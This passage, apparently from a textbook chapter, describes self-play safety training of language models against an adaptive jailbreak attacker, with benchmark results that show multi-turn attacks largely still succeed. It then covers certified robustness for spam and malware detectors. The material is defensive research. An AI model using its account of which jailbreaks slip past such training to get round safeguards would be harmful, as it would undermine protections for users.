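The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the conclusion, since all its replies score zero. If some prompt has no reply that scores above zero, an attacker who always sends that prompt and a defender who always refuses are in equilibrium.

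To prevent this, half of the training requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites them to look harmful without changing their purpose. The defender's payoff has two parts, one for avoiding harmful replies and one for refusing only harmful requests. With each part weighted 1, the defender's payoffs are as follows, and the attacker receives the opposite amount.

| Request | Reply | Defender's payoff |
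|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless reply without a refusal | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful reply | 0 |

With these weights, a payoff of zero no longer guarantees a safe reply, as the last row shows. The guarantee holds if avoiding harm has more weight than refusing correctly. The game the model actually plays is also not quite zero-sum, because both players earn a reward for using the required format and the attacker earns another for preserving the purpose of the request.

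Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, in percent. The middle column is for a defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary conversations.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
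| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmful replies, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Wins against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Self-play roughly halved the rate of harmful replies on all four tests, and on three of them it did better than training on fixed attacks. The model refused harmless requests slightly more often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell further, from 67.5% to 21.4%, but its win rate in ordinary conversation also fell, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

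The comparison with fixed attacks supports the central idea that a defender is better trained against an attacker that adapts. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. As with malware, the defender benefited from training against more varied attacks.

Harmful replies also became rarer when other judges scored the model under three automated attacks that adapt to it, which suggests that the defender had not just learned to satisfy the training judge's criteria. Two of these attacks use a single prompt, and their success rates against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third spreads the attack over a whole conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game allowed the attacker only one prompt per round, so it did not include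 this kind of attack, and the model learned little that helped against it.

A later paper, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), questions both the shared model and the zero-sum payoff. It argues that an attacker and a defender have different but not exactly opposite aims, and that training both roles in one set of weights can make them interfere with each other. For instance, the attacker may start refusing to write harmful prompts because the defender is learning to refuse. Its method trains two separate models, each with its own reward.

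*MAGIC* (2026) also uses two models and freezes one while the other learns. It first trains the attacker on its own, because a model that has already been safety-trained often refuses the role. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker before joint training begins, so that the defender doesn't dominate. A defender that wins too early has a low training loss because its attacker is weak, as with the malware detector trained against one added call at a time.

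## Guarantees for a single input

A certificate guarantees that no permitted change to a particular message alters the classifier's prediction, whereas a bound on average risk doesn't identify which messages are vulnerable. For a linear classifier, a filter's owner can get a certificate by sorting the features' contributions to the message's margin.

### Checking one email

Suppose the invented filter also has weights of 1 for "cheap" and 0.8 for "order", and it blocks the following email.

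| Word | Weight | Count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| pills | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| free | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| order | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| meeting | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The email's score is 4.3. An attacker who may delete K words does the most damage by removing the K largest positive contributions, so the owner subtracts these and checks whether the result is still positive. The score is 2.3 after one deletion, 0.8 after two and −0.2 after three, so the email is certified against up to two deletions. The check is exact because when it fails, the owner has found an edit that changes the classification, in this case deleting "cheap", "pills" and "free".

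For rescaling, the owner subtracts the K largest amounts of damage. With FSCALE's limits of 0.5 and 8, the attacker can repeat "meeting" eight times, which lowers the score by 7, so the email has no certificate for even one rescaled word. If the upper limit is 5, the score falls by 4, to 0.3, and the email has a certificate for K = 1.

Insertion is even simpler, since the best words to add are the same for every spam message. If the attacker may add two copies of one word, he adds "thesis" twice and lowers any score by 4. The owner can therefore certify every email that scores above 4 without sorting anything. But an email certified against each attack separately may still fail against both together. This email withstands either two deletions or two added copies of "thesis", but deleting "cheap" and adding "thesis" twice lowers its score to −1.7.

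### Why sorting fails for neural networks

Sorting fails for the small network from the previous section. Adding "meeting" or "thesis" alone has no effect, so a list of the separate effects would show no danger.

The owner could try every permitted edit, but only if the edits are very small. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) did this for single-character edits in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, where one news text had up to 85,686 edited versions. Checking a text took 15 to 29 seconds on average, and checking all pairs of edits was infeasible. The interval bounds that Chen and colleagues used for PDF files avoid such a search, but they require an input of fixed length, so they don't directly cover characters inserted into a text.

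### Scores that can only rise

A classifier is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its score. A linear classifier is monotone when it has no negative weights, which was the only safe choice against a spammer who can repeat words without limit. Decision trees and neural networks can also be monotone, and in them the effect of one feature can still depend on others.

If a monotone detector flags a program as malware, it also flags every program an attacker can make by adding features to it. Each detected malware program therefore has a certificate against unlimited insertion, which requires no computation. However, the detector can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that an input is benign. If a monotone spam filter blocks a message that contains only "pills", it must also block a pharmacy student's email that mentions "pills" once and "thesis" five times.

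Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs. For each available feature, they asked in which direction an attacker could easily change it. Imported libraries are easier to add than to remove. Digital signatures are easier to remove, since anyone can remove one but few malware authors can get one from a trusted company. Incer and colleagues therefore set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They left out features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. An attacker can also swap one way of loading a library for another, so they counted both ways as a single feature.

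They trained decision trees on the remaining features and tested them on programs scanned after the training period. On average over five test periods, the monotone detector found 61.9% of malware, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary detector found 74.6%, with 0.9% false alarms. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector had about twice as many features, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the monotone trees.

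A combined detector, which raises an alarm if either of the two does, recovered most of the loss. It found 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Its monotone part found 56%. An attacker cannot hide those programs by adding to them, but might still be able to disguise the other 17%.

An attacker can still delete features. Incer and colleagues say only that removing a library or a file operation is "not trivial", and they accept that a malware author may get the same result another way. Microsoft explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. If the model is linear, its owner can use sorting to check how many deletions a program's classification withstands, but trees and networks require another method.

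Both the features and the classifier must be monotone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives the example of a feature that records each byte value's share of a program's readable text. An attacker who cannot remove text can still lower one byte's share by adding text made of other bytes. The paper's tests used eight automated attacks to try to disguise 200 malware samples. With a standard set of features that includes such proportions, monotone trees withstood all the attacks on 73.5% of the samples, compared with 75% for ordinary trees.

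The monotone trees, using 40 features chosen because attackers find them hard to reduce, withstood every attack. Their AUC was only 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees with the same features. The ordinary trees withstood the attacks on 99% of the samples, so the choice of features accounted for nearly all the robustness in this experiment. The guarantee would matter more against an attacker with more than the 60 seconds allowed for each attack here.

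The idea also suits detectors that monitor a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models whose malware score never falls as the program's activity log grows. Once the score passes the threshold, later harmless-looking activity can't undo the detection, so the detector can stop the program at once.

### A smaller cost in accuracy

MalSets, the Android detector of Herzog and colleagues, achieves a monotone score with fewer restrictions on the model. A network turns each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest number across all the app's features, and the score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score. Only the weights of the final sum need to be non-negative, so the network that processes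 each feature can be trained without that constraint.

The table shows the average F-measure on unaltered apps over 30 months, in percent. All the detectors received 400 newly labelled apps each month.

| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Network with summed features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Network with maxima (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

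MalSets scores almost 10 points lower than its unrestricted version, but it is about as accurate as the ordinary network. When an attacker with full knowledge of the unrestricted version altered the malware it had detected, 96.5% evaded it. When the altered malware also entered the monthly updates, that version's F-measure fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how far the attacker pushed the score, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

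Part of the improvement comes from using more features. The other detectors in the table use only 10,000 features, whereas MalSets uses a text encoder that can process any feature name, including new ones. If a harmless app has all the features of a malware program, a monotone detector must give the app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of malware with the 10,000 features and 3% with all features.

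### Votes on inputs with most features hidden

Random deletion gives certificates for any classifier, including one that is neither linear nor monotone. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hide all but k randomly chosen features of an input and classify the rest. They repeat this many times, with a new random choice of features each time, and use the most common label. For images, they mark the hidden pixels as missing to distinguish them from black ones.

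Suppose the attacker changes ρ of the d features. The proof compares the votes before and after the change:

1. If none of the changed features is among the k visible ones, the classifier sees exactly the same thing as before and votes the same way.
2. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the visible features, where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k out of d. Of these, C(d − ρ, k) avoid all the changed features.
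3. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k) of the votes.
4. If the winning label has a share p of the votes and p − Δ is more than one half, it still wins after the attack.

The attacker may change up to ρ features in any way. In a bag of words, the attacker can therefore delete, insert or rescale up to ρ different words.

MNIST images have 784 pixels. With k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is 0.38, so an image has a certificate for 8 changed pixels if more than 88% of the votes agree. With 12 changed pixels, Δ is 0.51, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A smaller k makes Δ smaller but gives the classifier fewer pixels to use.

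Levine and Feizi report about 97% accuracy on MNIST with k = 45, and about 32% with k = 5. The median certificate covered 8 pixels on MNIST with k = 45, and 16 pixels on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. Attacks on the MNIST digits had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The true limit for a typical image is therefore between the certificate and the best attack tried so far.

There are too many ways to choose 45 of 784 pixels to count every vote, so the owner takes a random sample and uses a cautious estimate of p. The certificate therefore has a small, known probability of being wrong.

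### Votes on shortened copies

Hiding pixels works because every image has the same number of them. Inserting one byte into a program file shifts all the later bytes, so a position-by-position comparison would count almost all of them as changed. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes each byte with probability q, closes the gaps, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. The resulting certificate covers edits up to a certain Levenshtein distance, counted in bytes.

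The bound is easiest to derive for replaced bytes. Suppose a share μ of the copies of a malware file get the label "malware", and the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what is left could just as well have come from the original file. The attacker can influence only the remaining share of copies, 1 − qʳ. The altered file therefore still gets a share of at least

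μ − 1 + qʳ

of "malware" votes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With two labels, the prediction is safe as long as this share is above one half.

If μ is 0.9 and q is 0.995, the bound certifies 101 edits of any kind. An attacker who can only insert bytes is weaker. With probability qʳ, all r inserted bytes are deleted, which leaves an ordinary copy of the original. The share of "malware" votes is therefore at least μqʳ, which is enough to certify 117 insertions.

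Huang and colleagues tested the method on Windows programs with MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. The last column shows the largest certificate the formula allows when the vote is unanimous.

| Probability of deletion | Accuracy | Median certificate (bytes) | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
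| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

Surprisingly, a detector can lose 199 of every 200 bytes and still be right 96.5% of the time. Accuracy fell more on a second dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% when the probability of deletion was 99%. The median certificates are almost as large as they can be, so their size depends almost entirely on the deletion rate, and a classifier that voted more consistently could hardly improve them.

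The owner can get larger certificates for malware by requiring fewer than half of the votes for an alarm. With a 99.5% deletion rate, this raised the median certificate for malware to as much as 582 bytes without loss of accuracy. The formula implies that the detector then raises an alarm when only about 5% of the copies look malicious. Certificates for harmless programs become smaller, which matters less because few attackers want a harmless program flagged.

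Whether 137 bytes is a lot depends on the attack. It is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, but small edits can matter. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of their matches with a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* argues, however, that certificates for small changes suit malware poorly, since nobody looks at the code and the attacker can change as much as he likes as long as the program still works. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, four of six published attacks made far more edits than the certificates cover. Four of the six still succeeded least often against random deletion in these experiments, though the certificates do not guarantee this.

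Short texts can't lose 99.5% of their content, so *AdaptDel* adjusts the deletion rate to the text's length. *CERT-ED* (2024) also uses random deletion for text, and its certificate counts the second-placed label's votes. This can help when there are many labels and the winner has less than half of the votes.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Voting needs about a thousand runs of the classifier for each file, while the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues needs only one. They calculate a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that a single edit can never change the gap between the scores of two labels by more than G. If the predicted label leads by a gap g, it keeps its lead for at least g/G edits, rounded down.

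Suppose an edit can insert, delete or replace one copy of a word. In the linear filter, the most harmful edit replaces "pills" with "thesis", which lowers the score by 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The email with a score of 4.3 therefore has a certificate for one edit, since 4.3/3.5 is about 1.2. For a network, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a similar limit for each layer and multiply the limits to get G. This assumes that every layer magnifies the edit as much as it can, which rarely happens, so G is usually too high.

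The result gives no useful guarantees for networks trained in the ordinary way. One such network classified 89% of short film reviews correctly, but its G was about 2,850 and it had no certificates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. The table shows the percentage of texts that these networks classify correctly, before and after edits to single characters. For each collection, it reports the version with the most certificates for one edit.

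| Texts | No edits | One edit, every version tried | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake and real news (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

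Computing a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds on average. But the method failed to certify many texts whose classification no single edit could have changed, except on the last test, which was very small. These networks also have only one main layer and are far less accurate than ordinary ones.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to certify in this way. They have no finite Lipschitz constant unless modified, and most first group characters into larger units, so the effect of changing one letter is difficult to bound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave both problems open.

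### How certificates relate to the games

The games and the certificates deal with the same worst case at different times. FDROP's worst-case loss on a training message is below 1 exactly when the message keeps a positive margin after the worst K deletions. Each such message has a certificate for K deletions, and training is designed to produce many of these certificates. The other methods also need suitable training, without which they give few useful certificates. Huang and colleagues, for example, train their classifier on shortened copies.

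The game's guarantees for new messages depend on those messages coming from the same source as the training set, but a certificate for a single email doesn't. The owner can compute one even for an email from a stranger's inbox, for K = 1, 2 or 3, without retraining. The owner can't know in advance how many future emails will have a certificate.

A certificate is also useful when the spammer has already edited the message. Suppose the filter lets a message through with a certificate for ten edits of any kind. If the spammer made at most ten edits, the certificate also covers the original, so the filter would have let that through too. The edits didn't change the filter's decision, although it may have been wrong about both versions. This argument holds only if the distance is the same in both directions. If the spammer deleted words, a certificate against further deletions doesn't cover the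 original, so the owner has to check insertions instead.

A valid certificate can also cover edits that change the meaning, as in the image attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier's prediction for the first sentence is certified against replacing any one word, it gives all three sentences the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them.
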